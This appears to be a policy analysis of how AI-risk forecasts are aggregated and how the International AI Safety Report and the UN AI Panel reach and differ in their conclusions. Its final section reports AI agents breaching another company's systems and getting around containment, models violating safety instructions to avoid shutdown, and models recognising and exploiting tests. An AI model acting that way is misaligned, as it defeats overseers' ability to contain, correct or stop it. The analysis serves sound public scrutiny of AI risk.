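The mean is the right choice for a government that thinks each expert is equally likely to be correct. It gives weight to the possibility that the most worried expert is right, which is sensible when the harm would be enormous, but it also lets one alarmist largely determine the result.

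The median protects against that, and against typing errors and people who misread the question. But it can hide real concern. Suppose three experts rate three risks, and each gives a different risk a 30% chance and the other two 1%. The median for every risk is then 1%. A list of medians would make all three risks look small, although each expert is seriously concerned about one of them.

The case for the geometric mean of odds is that it handles new evidence consistently. Suppose all four experts consider a new test result twice as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Each of them should double their odds. The geometric mean gives the same result whether they update before or after combining their forecasts. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities gives 11.3% if they update first and 12.3% if they combine first. However, one very confident sceptic can pull the geometric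 mean down a long way, and a single answer of zero makes the combined forecast zero.

I would lean towards the mean when deciding how much to spend on preventing a disaster, but competent teams would not all choose the same rule. Researchers can test these rules on short-term questions whose answers are now known, but the results may not be a good guide to rare catastrophes, where the experts' answers are much further apart.

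The choice between mean and median makes a large difference with real data. For the broad extinction question in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median was 5% and the mean was about 16%, because a minority gave very high answers. The Delphi study reports means. Its medians would probably be lower, and anyone can check this because the data are public.

Forecasts of dates need an extra step. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that AI Impacts respondents each gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and that an analyst must fit a curve to each set before combining the forecasts. For example, many curves fit a forecast of 10% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100, and they give different probabilities for 2035. Adamczewski notes that both fitting and combining involve judgement calls.

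### Merging likelihood and severity

The usual way to rank risks is to multiply the probability of each one by the harm it would cause. Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, as advising organisations to prioritise in this way. Take two risks:

- Risk A has a 50% chance of happening and would cause 10 units of harm, so it scores 0.5 × 10 = 5.
- Risk B has a 1% chance of happening and would cause 1,000 units of harm, so it scores 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.

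Risk B ranks first. If its probability were 0.3% instead of 1%, it would score 3 and Risk A would rank first. The two would tie if Risk B's probability were 0.5%.

A cut from 1% to 0.3% is a little more than a factor of three, which is small compared with the disagreements described above. In the example with four experts, switching from the mean to the geometric mean of odds changed the result by slightly more than that. The tournament's AI experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of five to six on catastrophe and about eight on extinction. Even the change of wording that moved the median extinction forecast between 5% and 10% would produce a tie.

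In the tournament, the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 (4%) was more likely than an AI catastrophe (2.1%). Nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 8%, while AI specialists put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12%. Both questions used the same threshold for deaths, so a government ranking the two threats by likelihood would have put AI second if it had asked the superforecasters and first if it had asked the specialists.

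However, disagreement doesn't always change a ranking. If one group's probabilities were eight times lower for every risk, the order would stay the same. The tournament order changed because the groups' probabilities differed by only a factor of two for nuclear weapons but by much more for AI. The order is also less likely to change when scores are far apart. If Risk B had scored 500 instead of 10, its probability would have to be wrong by a factor of 100 before Risk A overtook it. A government can therefore trust the distinction between the top and bottom of a list more than the order of neighbouring risks.

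The harm figures are at least as uncertain as the probabilities, and the Delphi study's main ranking is easy to misread because it uses mean severity, an average of levels from 1 to 5 that treats every step as equal. "Substantial" harm (3) meant between 1 and 99 casualties, while "catastrophic" harm (5) meant more than a million deaths. A risk certain to cause substantial harm scores 3, and so does a risk with a 50% chance of negligible harm (1) and a 50% chance of catastrophe. If the first would kill 50 people and the second might kill a million, the expected number of deaths is 50 for the first and 500,000 for the second.

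False information scored almost the same as weapons and cyberattacks in the study (3.44 and 3.49), but the experts gave it a 12.8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. A government that mainly wants to avoid the worst outcomes should rank risks by the chance of catastrophe rather than by score, keeping in mind that the study defined catastrophe broadly.

### Agreement and accuracy

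Experts who agree can still be wrong, and recent forecasts of AI progress are a good test of their accuracy. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

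Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most other forecasters expected. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd also predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year before then. The AI Impacts survey of December 2024, introduced in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, was even further off. Its median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In October 2026 Todd wrote that AI seemed to have solved one of those in September, although formal validation could take several years.

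A newer forecast shows that close agreement between different groups does not guarantee accuracy. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task, measured in human working time, AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median answers of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. But according to Todd, AI had already reached three hours in April, while the survey was still open.

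Some forecasts were too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described extremely fast progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, found that the quantities they could measure had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Todd still counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. Someone who trusted the consensus and dismissed the outliers would have been further from the truth.

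Todd's comparison is limited because the misses are closer to one shared mistake than to a dozen separate ones. Progress sped up after 2024, and forecasters who expected a return to the older, slower trend would have been wrong on many questions at once. Asking more experts wouldn't have helped much, because averaging only removes errors that differ from person to person.

It's harder to say what this means for forecasts of risk. Faster progress leaves less time to prepare, so experts who expected slow progress may have set their probabilities of catastrophe too low. But a capable AI system doesn't automatically cause harm, and Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. The superforecasters' record on AI progress does weaken the case for preferring their low risk estimates from the tournament simply because they are good at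 predicting geopolitics. They have since changed their minds about the pace of progress, and in the spring 2026 survey the median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did.

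## Who decides what the international AI reports say

When experts disagree about a sentence in the International AI Safety Report, the chair settles the wording. On the UN Panel, the 40 members have to reach a broad consensus.

### The chair's last word

The UK government's 2024 procedures for the International AI Safety Report give the chair final authority over the scope, the choice of writers and the content, including the wording. An Expert Advisory Panel, mostly nominated by governments, comments on drafts. If its members disagree about the text, the procedures work like this:

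1. The chair and the secretariat try to bring the advisers to a consensus.
2. If that fails, the chair decides.
3. The advisers receive a near-final version, and any who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

Under the procedures, only the advisers have this last option, although the writers often know the evidence on their own topic better. According to the government's list of members, the advisers are also supposed to "share and promote the findings" in their own countries, which might make some of them reluctant to object in print.

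The procedures applied only to the interim and final versions of the first report, and officials wrote that the procedures should be reviewed and updated before any later report. The UK government (2025) confirmed that the January 2025 edition followed them. There is no sign that they were revised for the 2026 edition. By July 2025, when writing was about to begin, the government's page for the procedures listed only one change, to the list of advisers.

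Bengio and colleagues describe the 2026 arrangement a little differently. They write that the writing team, led by Bengio as chair, "jointly had full discretion" over the content, while the chair had "ultimate responsibility". Both descriptions could be accurate if the writers normally decided and Bengio stepped in only when they couldn't agree, but readers can't tell how often he did.

The 2026 edition's table of contents lists no appendix of differing views. This could mean that all the advisers agreed with the text, or that some objected and then accepted the chair's decision.

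Outside specialists read early versions of the draft, and a later version went to the advisory panel, 24 senior advisers, 18 companies (including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI) and 30 civil society organisations. At least five of the civil society organisations were also the home institutions of people on the writing team, so the review was slightly less external than it looks. Bengio and colleagues write that they incorporated feedback "where appropriate", but they don't mention any public record of the comments or their replies. If a company asked for a change to a passage about its own models, outsiders can't see how the writers responded.

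Putting one person in charge makes it easier to finish a report on time and keep it coherent, but the result may depend heavily on who that person is. The senior advisers to the 2026 edition included Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI is better understood as a normal technology that will spread gradually. If either of them had been chair, the same drafts and comments might have led to a noticeably different report.

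### Forty members and no published rules

The UN Panel started with fewer rules. Its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, and allows the Panel to set up working groups. The resolution contains no procedure for agreeing on a text or settling a disagreement.

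In *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes that governments adopted a vague resolution because they couldn't agree on detailed principles. The panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs therefore had to work out the rules themselves.

Several governments have asked what those rules are. When the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, the British representative urged them to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish what they agreed, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. In June the European Union asked the co-chairs how the Panel settles real scientific disagreements and how its report would reflect them. The Panel doesn't appear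 to have published any rules of procedure since.

The best account of how the members worked is an automatic transcript of that June briefing, UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Bengio told governments that the members had divided themselves among seven working groups, one for each domain in the report. Every member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. Each group had a volunteer facilitator, who kept it on schedule but had no extra say over the content. After a meeting in Madrid in April, the members also formed a small group to make urgent editorial decisions, with at least one volunteer from each working group.

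This process is more open than a single chair's decision, at least for those inside it. However, Bengio described consulting outside experts as something the Panel might set up later, so the July report probably had much less external review than the International AI Safety Report.

In the United Nations report, the members describe their agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous". They don't say how many members had to accept a sentence before it went in.

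The threshold can change the report's wording. Suppose 36 of the 40 members would accept calling a harm "likely", while the other four would accept only "possible". The wording would be "possible" if the rule required unanimity and "likely" if it required 90% support. Under unanimity, replacing those four with people who accept "likely" would change the text even though the other 36 had not changed their minds.

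Maria Ressa, the Panel's other co-chair, told the General Assembly that consensus had made the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". That would be right if only the more worried members compromised. But Ressa also said that members who have to agree "build toward the center", which means the less worried members must have compromised too, and some passages may express more concern than those members feel. Without a record of the disagreements, a government can't tell whether compromise raised or lowered the concern expressed in a given passage.

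Ressa also reported that national differences were not the hardest part, and that members easily reached consensus across national lines on most issues. This is mildly encouraging for reproducibility because it suggests that a panel with a different mix of nationalities might have written something similar, though it is weaker evidence about a panel with a different mix of disciplines.

### How the climate panel reaches agreed text

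The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate science for governments since 1988, is the usual model for bodies of this kind. Governments and other organisations nominate candidates, and the IPCC's elected scientific leaders choose teams of authors from among them. Experts review the teams' first draft, then both experts and governments review the second.

IPCC authors have to respond to every review comment, and the IPCC publishes the comments and replies with the finished report. For the 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors responded to more than 78,000 comments. An outsider who thinks the authors ignored an important study can look up whether a reviewer raised it and how the authors replied, which isn't possible with either AI report.

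Governments then approve the short summary for policymakers line by line, in a meeting where the authors make sure the wording stays consistent with the underlying chapters. Governments accept the chapters as a whole, without editing them line by line.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes | a team the chair appoints | the 40 members | author teams, chosen from nominations |
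| Who settles the wording | the chair | the members, with no published threshold | authors for the chapters; governments, with authors present, for the summary |
| Replies to reviewers | no public record described | no outside review described | published |
| Unresolved disagreement | advisers may add a note | no published rule | governments may have differing views recorded |

Line-by-line approval shifts some discretion from authors to governments. In Berlin in 2014, delegates met to approve the summary of a report on limiting climate change. Robert Stavins, who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained afterwards that they had removed almost 75% of the summary's text on that subject because one government or another objected to it. The material remained in the chapter itself.

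A second team that took its own draft to the same governments might well have ended up with a similar summary. But the summary would be reproducible mainly because those governments had objected to the same sentences both times, which is not a good reason to trust it.

The IPCC's process is also slow. Oweke puts its assessment cycle at six to seven years, while the UN Panel has to report every year. During the negotiations over the Panel, developing countries wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding it, and richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. According to the Panel's FAQ, its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval".

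### Terms for confidence

The IPCC also restricts the words its authors use to describe uncertainty. Under its guidance, authors assess a finding roughly as follows:

1. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, considering its type, amount, quality and consistency.
2. They rate the agreement as low, medium or high.
3. They combine the two ratings into a level of confidence, from very low to very high.
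4. If they can estimate a probability, they use a term with a fixed range. "Likely" means at least 66%, for example, and "very likely" means at least 90%.

Under the guidance, confidence should rise with evidence and agreement, but by design, authors can assign different confidence levels to the same pair of ratings. Given limited evidence and high agreement, one team might choose medium confidence and another might choose low.

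IPCC authors have used the terms inconsistently. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, a body set up by national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's work and found that its 2007 report on climate impacts expressed high confidence in some statements that had little evidence. The IPCC then tightened its guidance. A decade later, Scott Janzwood interviewed IPCC authors who had worked on more recent reports and found that they still differed on how the confidence and likelihood scales fit together.

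Readers also have trouble with the terms. For a study published in 2014, David Budescu and colleagues asked members of the public in 24 countries what probabilities they thought IPCC sentences conveyed. People typically gave answers closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they might take "very likely" to mean about 70%. Printing the numerical range next to the word brought their answers closer to the official meaning.

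Even so, an imperfect scale is probably better than none. In its executive summary, the UN Panel warns that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", without giving a probability range for "may". The superforecasters and AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament could all have agreed with that sentence, although the experts thought an AI catastrophe was nearly six times as likely as the superforecasters did. A second panel could also endorse it while holding quite different views of the risk from the UN Panel's.

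A scale would also help with claims with several parts. The Panel writes that studies show AI lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy bioengineered agents, but that the extent of the risk is poorly understood. Under IPCC guidance, the Panel could have rated the evidence and agreement for each half separately. Another team could then have disputed one of the ratings, for example by arguing that there are too few studies of novices to count as "medium" evidence.

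### How much two related reports add up to

If both international reports reach the same conclusion, a government might reasonably be more confident in it. How much more confident depends on how independently the two groups worked.

The safety report and the UN Panel share several senior people. Bengio leads the report and co-leads the panel. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf were senior advisers to the 2026 report and are now members of the UN Panel. Balaraman Ravindran, also a member, was India's nominee to the advisory panel for the 2025 report. The UN's nominee to that advisory panel was Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat.

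That makes at least four of the UN Panel's 40 members, a small share. But the headcount probably understates Bengio's influence, since he makes the final decisions on one report and helps run the group that writes the other. Still, the other 36 or so members brought their own knowledge to the UN report, and Bengio formally has one voice among 40.

The texts are also connected. Three of the UN report's 386 references are to the International AI Safety Report series, and two of those are to the same 2026 edition. These references are few, but the UN Panel relies on that edition for one of its main messages. Bengio and colleagues organised their report around an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may choose measures that don't work, and those who wait for proof may act too late. The UN Panel presents the same dilemma under the same name and cites the 2026 edition for it,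 so a government that reads both reports is seeing one argument twice rather than two separate findings.

A formula from statistics shows how quickly such links reduce the value of a second opinion. Suppose *n* reports each estimate the same quantity, their errors are equally large on average, and the errors of any two reports have correlation ρ. If each report's error has variance σ², the variance of their average is:

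σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

If *m* reports were fully independent, the variance of their average would be σ² / m. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of independent reports:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Two reports with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 2 / 1.6 = 1.25 independent reports, so the second adds only a quarter as much as a fully independent one would.

| Correlation of errors | Two reports count as | Ten reports count as |
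|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.54 | 2.70 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.10 |

The 0.6 is illustrative. Nobody has measured the correlation between the two AI reports, and it can't be calculated from the number of shared members or references. The formula still shows that adding reports of the same kind helps very little. With a correlation of 0.6, even an unlimited number of reports would count as fewer than 1.7 independent ones (1 / 0.6).

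Whether two teams are independent depends on whether their errors are correlated, not their conclusions. If both correctly report that AI has become better at mathematics, they agree because it's true, and their agreement doesn't suggest that they influenced each other. Publication bias can mislead two teams even if they have no members in common. Some correlation between their errors is therefore unavoidable, and shared members and citations probably add to it.

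The correlation must also differ from claim to claim. It is probably close to 1 for the evidence dilemma, which the UN Panel took from the other report. It may be much lower for labour markets, where both groups could draw on a large economic literature and their own specialists. Child safety is one of the UN Panel's domains but has no section in the 2026 safety report, so governments effectively have only one international assessment of it.

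### The dispute over the UN Panel's independence

Critics of the UN Panel have mostly been concerned with independence in another sense, freedom from the influence of companies and governments. A week after the preliminary report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) that the Panel had not demonstrated this independence. They stress that they have no evidence that anyone has captured the Panel, but they object that it asks the public to trust its members without providing the information needed to check them. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, so at least one of these critics is not opposed to having such a panel.

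The Panel names its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. But Tucker and colleagues point out that it doesn't disclose how much each gave, whether the gifts came with conditions, or what interests individual members have. They also object that the report smooths over disagreement, although part of the Panel's stated mission is to document it.

Tucker and colleagues also object that the Panel relies on evidence from AI developers and people close to them for its claims about capabilities, even though it warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. Their examples are benchmark scores and the estimate of how quickly the length of tasks that AI agents can complete is doubling. The second example is weaker because that estimate comes from METR, a non-profit evaluator. But METR depends on developers for access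 to some models, and the general point is fair because the Panel doesn't explain how it corrects for the source of its evidence.

They also think the report gives frontier AI and catastrophic risk too much prominence compared with the everyday harms of existing systems, and that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the Panel's best-known members. This seems overstated, because the executive summary's discussion of risk opens with child sexual abuse material, deepfakes and chatbots' effects on mental health, and two of the seven working groups dealt with human rights, democracy, culture and child safety. But they are right that the Panel hasn't explained how it chose its priorities.

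The Panel had described its safeguards before this criticism appeared, and they answer part of it:

- Members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they are nominated and throughout their term.
- They serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government or other source.
- No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation.
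- The UN staff who help with drafting report to the Panel on matters of content.
- The secretariat does not direct the scientific work.

These rules, along with the lack of any UN approval step, largely address the worry that governments might filter the text as they do at the IPCC. The rules do less to address the worry about industry influence. According to Oweke, four of the 40 members work mainly for large US technology companies. The disclosure rule means someone at the UN should know about such members' interests, but it doesn't let readers judge them, and the Panel has not described when a member must withdraw from a discussion.

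Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish each member's declaration. That is more than the IPCC does, since its authors disclose their interests confidentially to a standing committee. The European Medicines Agency keeps a public, searchable database. The International AI Safety Report is also supposed to be open about contributors' interests under the UK procedures. The 2026 edition lists the writers' institutions but not their shareholdings or consulting work.

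The dispute continued in September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had helped finance OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Such ties would be a good reason to publish the declarations, but they wouldn't show that anyone changed a sentence in the report.

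Even a panel with no conflicts of interest could write a report that another panel would not reproduce. To find out how much the Panel's text depends on who its members are, outsiders would need a record of what the members disagreed about and how they settled it, as well as a list of their financial interests.

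## Where the AI risk reports agree and differ, and why

The 2026 International AI Safety Report came out in February, and the UN Panel's preliminary report followed in July. Both cover jobs, biological misuse, manipulation and loss of control over AI, so a government could turn to either for advice on those four risks. The groups that wrote them share a chair, and the Panel cites the earlier report, so we expect the two reports to agree fairly often.

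Neither group formally rated its confidence in its conclusions on these risks. The table lists each conclusion with any limitations the group noted.

| Risk | Bengio and colleagues, February | United Nations, July |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Early evidence shows no effect on overall employment, but some signs of lower demand for early-career workers. Economists disagree about the future. | Effects differ between countries. Research does not yet allow a clear conclusion. |
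| Biological misuse | AI can give expert-level laboratory instructions. It is hard to assess how far material barriers still hold people back. | AI is lowering the expertise needed. The actual extent of the risk is poorly understood. |
| Manipulation | AI can match human writers at changing beliefs in experiments. Real-world use is documented but not yet widespread. | AI-assisted disinformation is undermining trustworthy information. The path from individual conversations to effects on society is poorly understood. |
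| Loss of control | Current systems lack the capabilities to pose this risk, but are improving in relevant areas. | Reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and some agents already break instructions. |

The next table lists the main studies the Panel cites on each risk and shows how many were public before December 2025, the safety report's cut-off. Both groups could have used at most that many of these studies, and they may have used fewer.

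| Risk | Main studies the UN Panel cites | Public before the cut-off | Likely cause of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | a US payroll study and a Danish study of chatbot users | 2 of 2 | different reading of similar evidence |
| Biological misuse | none for its main claim | not applicable | impossible to tell |
| Manipulation | two experiments on political persuasion | 1 of 2 | mostly emphasis |
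| Loss of control | three papers on deception and on models that recognise tests | 3 of 3 | emphasis |

Newer evidence explains little here, but it matters more for cyberattacks, which both reports also cover. In February, Bengio and colleagues' main example was a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. By July, the Panel could describe Mythos, an Anthropic model that in April had found flaws in major operating systems that people had missed for decades. Any team writing in July would have had to include evidence like this.

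### Biological misuse and manipulation

The Panel's conclusion on biological misuse is similar to that of Bengio and colleagues, but stronger. Bengio and colleagues write that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. The Panel writes that studies show AI lowering the expertise needed to develop them.

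Failing to rule out an effect doesn't show that it exists. Suppose a company gives 60 novices an AI model and another 60 only a search engine, and asks all of them to plan a difficult laboratory procedure. Six succeed with the model and three without it, a difference of 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to 14 points. The company can't rule out that its model helps a good deal, so it has a reason to add safeguards, but it hasn't shown that the model helps.

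The United Nations report gives no reference for the stronger claim, although it gives one for the next item in the same list, on environmental harm. Readers can't tell whether the Panel used newer studies than the February report did or drew a stronger conclusion from the same ones. The list covers subjects on which the Panel can't yet draw confident conclusions, so the Panel was not presenting the claim as certain.

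The reports come closest to contradicting each other on manipulation. The February report says that real-world use of AI for manipulation is not yet widespread, while the Panel writes that deepfakes have heavily influenced some elections. The Panel is less definite elsewhere in its report. It notes in a later box on elections that some experts dispute whether AI interfered in the recent cases, and it lists how individual conversations lead to social harm as a poorly understood evidence gap. Different working groups may have drafted these passages, in which case the disagreement between the two reports is partly also a disagreement within the Panel's report.

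The experiments are consistent with both positions. The Panel cites a finding that extra training can make a model up to 51% more persuasive. This increase is relative, so a model that normally shifts opinions by 4 points would shift them by about 6. The Panel also reports that one model optimised for persuasion moved opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points in a controlled experiment, which is a very large effect. Neither figure measures how often anyone does this outside an experiment, which is the question the February authors were answering.

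Kobi Hackenburg, lead author of the study behind the 51% figure, was also an informal reviewer of the safety report. The study's preprint came out in July 2025, well before the cut-off, so the February authors very probably knew about it. The other main experiment appeared in *Nature* in early December, just too late. One extra paper probably doesn't explain the difference in tone. The Panel had a working group on human rights, information and democracy, whose members would naturally put more weight on damage to public debate.

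The "evidence dilemma", which the Panel took from the safety report, is the one case where we can be sure that the Panel read the same source differently. Bengio and colleagues warn against acting too early as well as too late, but the Panel's executive summary mentions only the danger of acting too late. A finance minister who relied on that summary to decide whether to fund an untested safety programme would miss the warning about acting too early.

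### Young workers and the choice of studies

The evidence on jobs best shows how much the choice of studies matters, because several studies now cover similar questions.

The United Nations report compares findings on AI and work from the United States and Denmark. In the United States, employment fell by roughly 15% among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, relative to others. In Denmark, the effects on employment, hours and wages were close to zero. The report treats this variation as evidence that the same technology can produce different outcomes under different institutions.

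Institutions may explain the gap between the US and Danish results, but these two studies are weak evidence for that because they differ in more than the country. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from a large US payroll company to compare age groups and occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations about their use of chatbots and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Their main estimates covered workers of all ages. To show that institutions explain the gap, someone would need to compare the same age group in both countries over the same years with the same method.

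Bengio and colleagues' summary suggests a simpler explanation. If AI has reduced demand for early-career workers but has not affected overall employment, a study of young workers will find a fall in employment where a study of all workers may find none, even in the same country.

The Panel also made a small copying error. In its chapter on the economy, it reports that roughly 60% of US employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940, but in the executive summary it gives the figure as "over 60%" and the year as 1945. The cited study covers 1940 to 2018. The error changes nothing important, but the REPRISE team repeatedly found extraction errors of this kind in medical reviews.

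Three more studies have appeared since July:

- In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who work at Stanford, published *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.
- In October the Banque de France reported, in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. It found no discernible fall in total headcount.
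- In November the news site Head Topics covered a Statistics Canada study under the headline *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. The Stanford figure is a gap between two groups. The gap would be 19% if employment in exposed jobs fell from 100 to 81 while employment in other jobs stayed at 100, or if exposed jobs stayed at 100 while the others grew to about 123. So the figure doesn't mean that AI has eliminated 19% of young people's jobs, and the paper's title warns against reading it as widespread displacement.

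The French results can both be true because hiring reacts much faster than headcount. Suppose 100 people leave and 100 join an occupation of 1,000 workers each year. If employers cut hiring by 10%, headcount would fall to 990 after a year. This 1% fall would be easy to miss among normal variation.

The Canadian result bears on whether AI caused the fall in hiring of young people. If hiring falls just as much in jobs that AI barely affects, a weak economy is a better explanation. The Stanford team compared jobs exposed to AI with others to remove such general trends, so the US and Canada may really differ. The difference in results could also come from how each team measured exposure.

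Now suppose three reviewers answer the question "Is AI costing young people jobs?" and each uses a different inclusion rule.

| Inclusion rule | Studies included | Studies that find a larger fall for young people in exposed jobs | What the reviewer would probably conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| US payroll data only | Stanford 2025 and 2026 | 2 of 2 | Yes, and the gap may be growing. |
| National statistics only | Denmark, France, Canada | 1 of 3 | Probably not much, though hiring in France needs watching. |
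| All of them | all five | 3 of 5 | Young people are finding it harder to enter exposed jobs in some countries. Total employment has held up, and AI's share of the blame is unsettled. |

Each rule is defensible. US payroll records are large, recent and detailed by age. National statistics are more likely to cover the whole workforce, and they don't depend on one company's clients. Including everything uses the most information, but it mixes results that aren't directly comparable.

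Even the rule "national statistics only" is vague enough that reviewers could apply it differently. A strict reviewer might exclude the Banque de France study because the bank is a central bank, not a statistics office, and then none of the remaining studies would show a larger fall for young people. The two Stanford papers come from the same team, and a reviewer who counts them as one study would get two out of four under the widest rule instead of three out of five.

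Counting studies like this is crude because it ignores their size and quality. A careful reviewer would weight the studies, but would then have to decide how much an employment gap in one country should count relative to a fall in hiring in another.

I think the answer in the bottom row is the best of the three. It is close to what Bengio and colleagues wrote in February, when they had far less evidence. The Panel could have reached the same conclusion in July but chose to be more cautious. One reason was its concern that companies blame AI for layoffs that have other causes. Still, a labour ministry that reads "no clear conclusion" could decide to wait, while one that reads "signs of declining demand" for early-career workers could start looking at apprenticeships.

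Better forecasts of AI progress would probably not settle the longer-term question. The Panel cites a large exercise in which economists, AI researchers and others forecast the economic effects of AI under several scenarios. Most of the disagreement was between people considering the same scenario, so it was much more about how labour markets would absorb AI than about how capable AI would become.

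### Three descriptions of losing control

The reports' wording on loss of control changed twice in 2026, and only one of those changes followed a major new event. In September the UN Panel published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, in response to an incident that summer in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI breached systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

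| | Safety report, February | UN report, July | UN brief, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of loss of control | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it | no explicit definition | humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system |
| The situation now | current systems lack the capabilities | reliable methods for keeping control are lacking | stopping this incident does not show that humans will keep control of more capable agents |
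| Main evidence | models that recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them | laboratory experiments, plus growing evidence that agents break instructions | an incident in two companies' real systems, plus wider research |

The February and July statements are compatible, because today's systems could be too weak to escape human control while nobody has a reliable way to control stronger ones. But the July statement omits the reassuring half, that current systems lack the necessary capabilities. Its authors may have thought this was out of date, or some members may have objected to it. The papers they cited on deception and on recognising tests were all available to the February authors, so the change looks more like a choice than a response to new findings.

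In July, the Panel's most specific example was of AI systems that had violated safety instructions in laboratory settings to avoid being shut down. By September, the incident had given it an example from outside the laboratory. The press release for the September brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, quotes Bengio as saying that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". Disclosures from both companies and an investigation by METR, the non-profit evaluator, were also available. A different panel writing about AI agents that month would almost certainly have discussed the same event and used the same documents.

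It might not have used the same definition, though. Under the February definition, the incident was not a loss of control, because people stopped it. Under the September definition, it arguably was one for a while, since the agents got around restrictions meant to contain them. The Panel calls the incident only a warning of one possible route to losing control. But a government tracking "loss of control incidents" would count zero under the February definition and perhaps one under the September definition, even with no disagreement about the facts.

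The Panel also chose the subject itself. In July it had listed the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments among possible topics for its first briefs. It had also promised to respond to pressing issues as they arose, so changing course was legitimate. As a result, loss of control got a detailed follow-up within three months, while child safety, where the Panel had already described deaths and large-scale abuse, has not yet had one.

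The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses the strongest language, writing in its press release that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". In the same release, it acknowledges that the immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, and it calls agents that adopt goals of their own the "more insidious and grave concern". Both explanations could be right, in which case people should improve basic security and also worry about agents' goals, but the authors choose how much space to give each.

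In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) criticize the Panel for choosing this incident and for treating agents as a new kind of problem rather than a familiar failure of secure design and oversight. They think the system did what its developers had built it to do. In their view, a harmful shortcut was the logical result of giving it a fixed goal, weak rules and no legitimate way to reach the goal. They also want more attention to legal liability, which they think the Panel treats as difficult and then mostly sets aside in its brief.

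Tucker and colleagues also object to the brief's language. The brief explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and don't imply a humanlike mind. Tucker and colleagues argue that it then doesn't follow its own warning, for example when it describes agents as "willingly" taking a risk for the benefit of the group. That criticism of the wording seems fair, but it does little to weaken the safety concern, because a system that reliably finds harmful shortcuts is dangerous whether or not it has anything like an intention.

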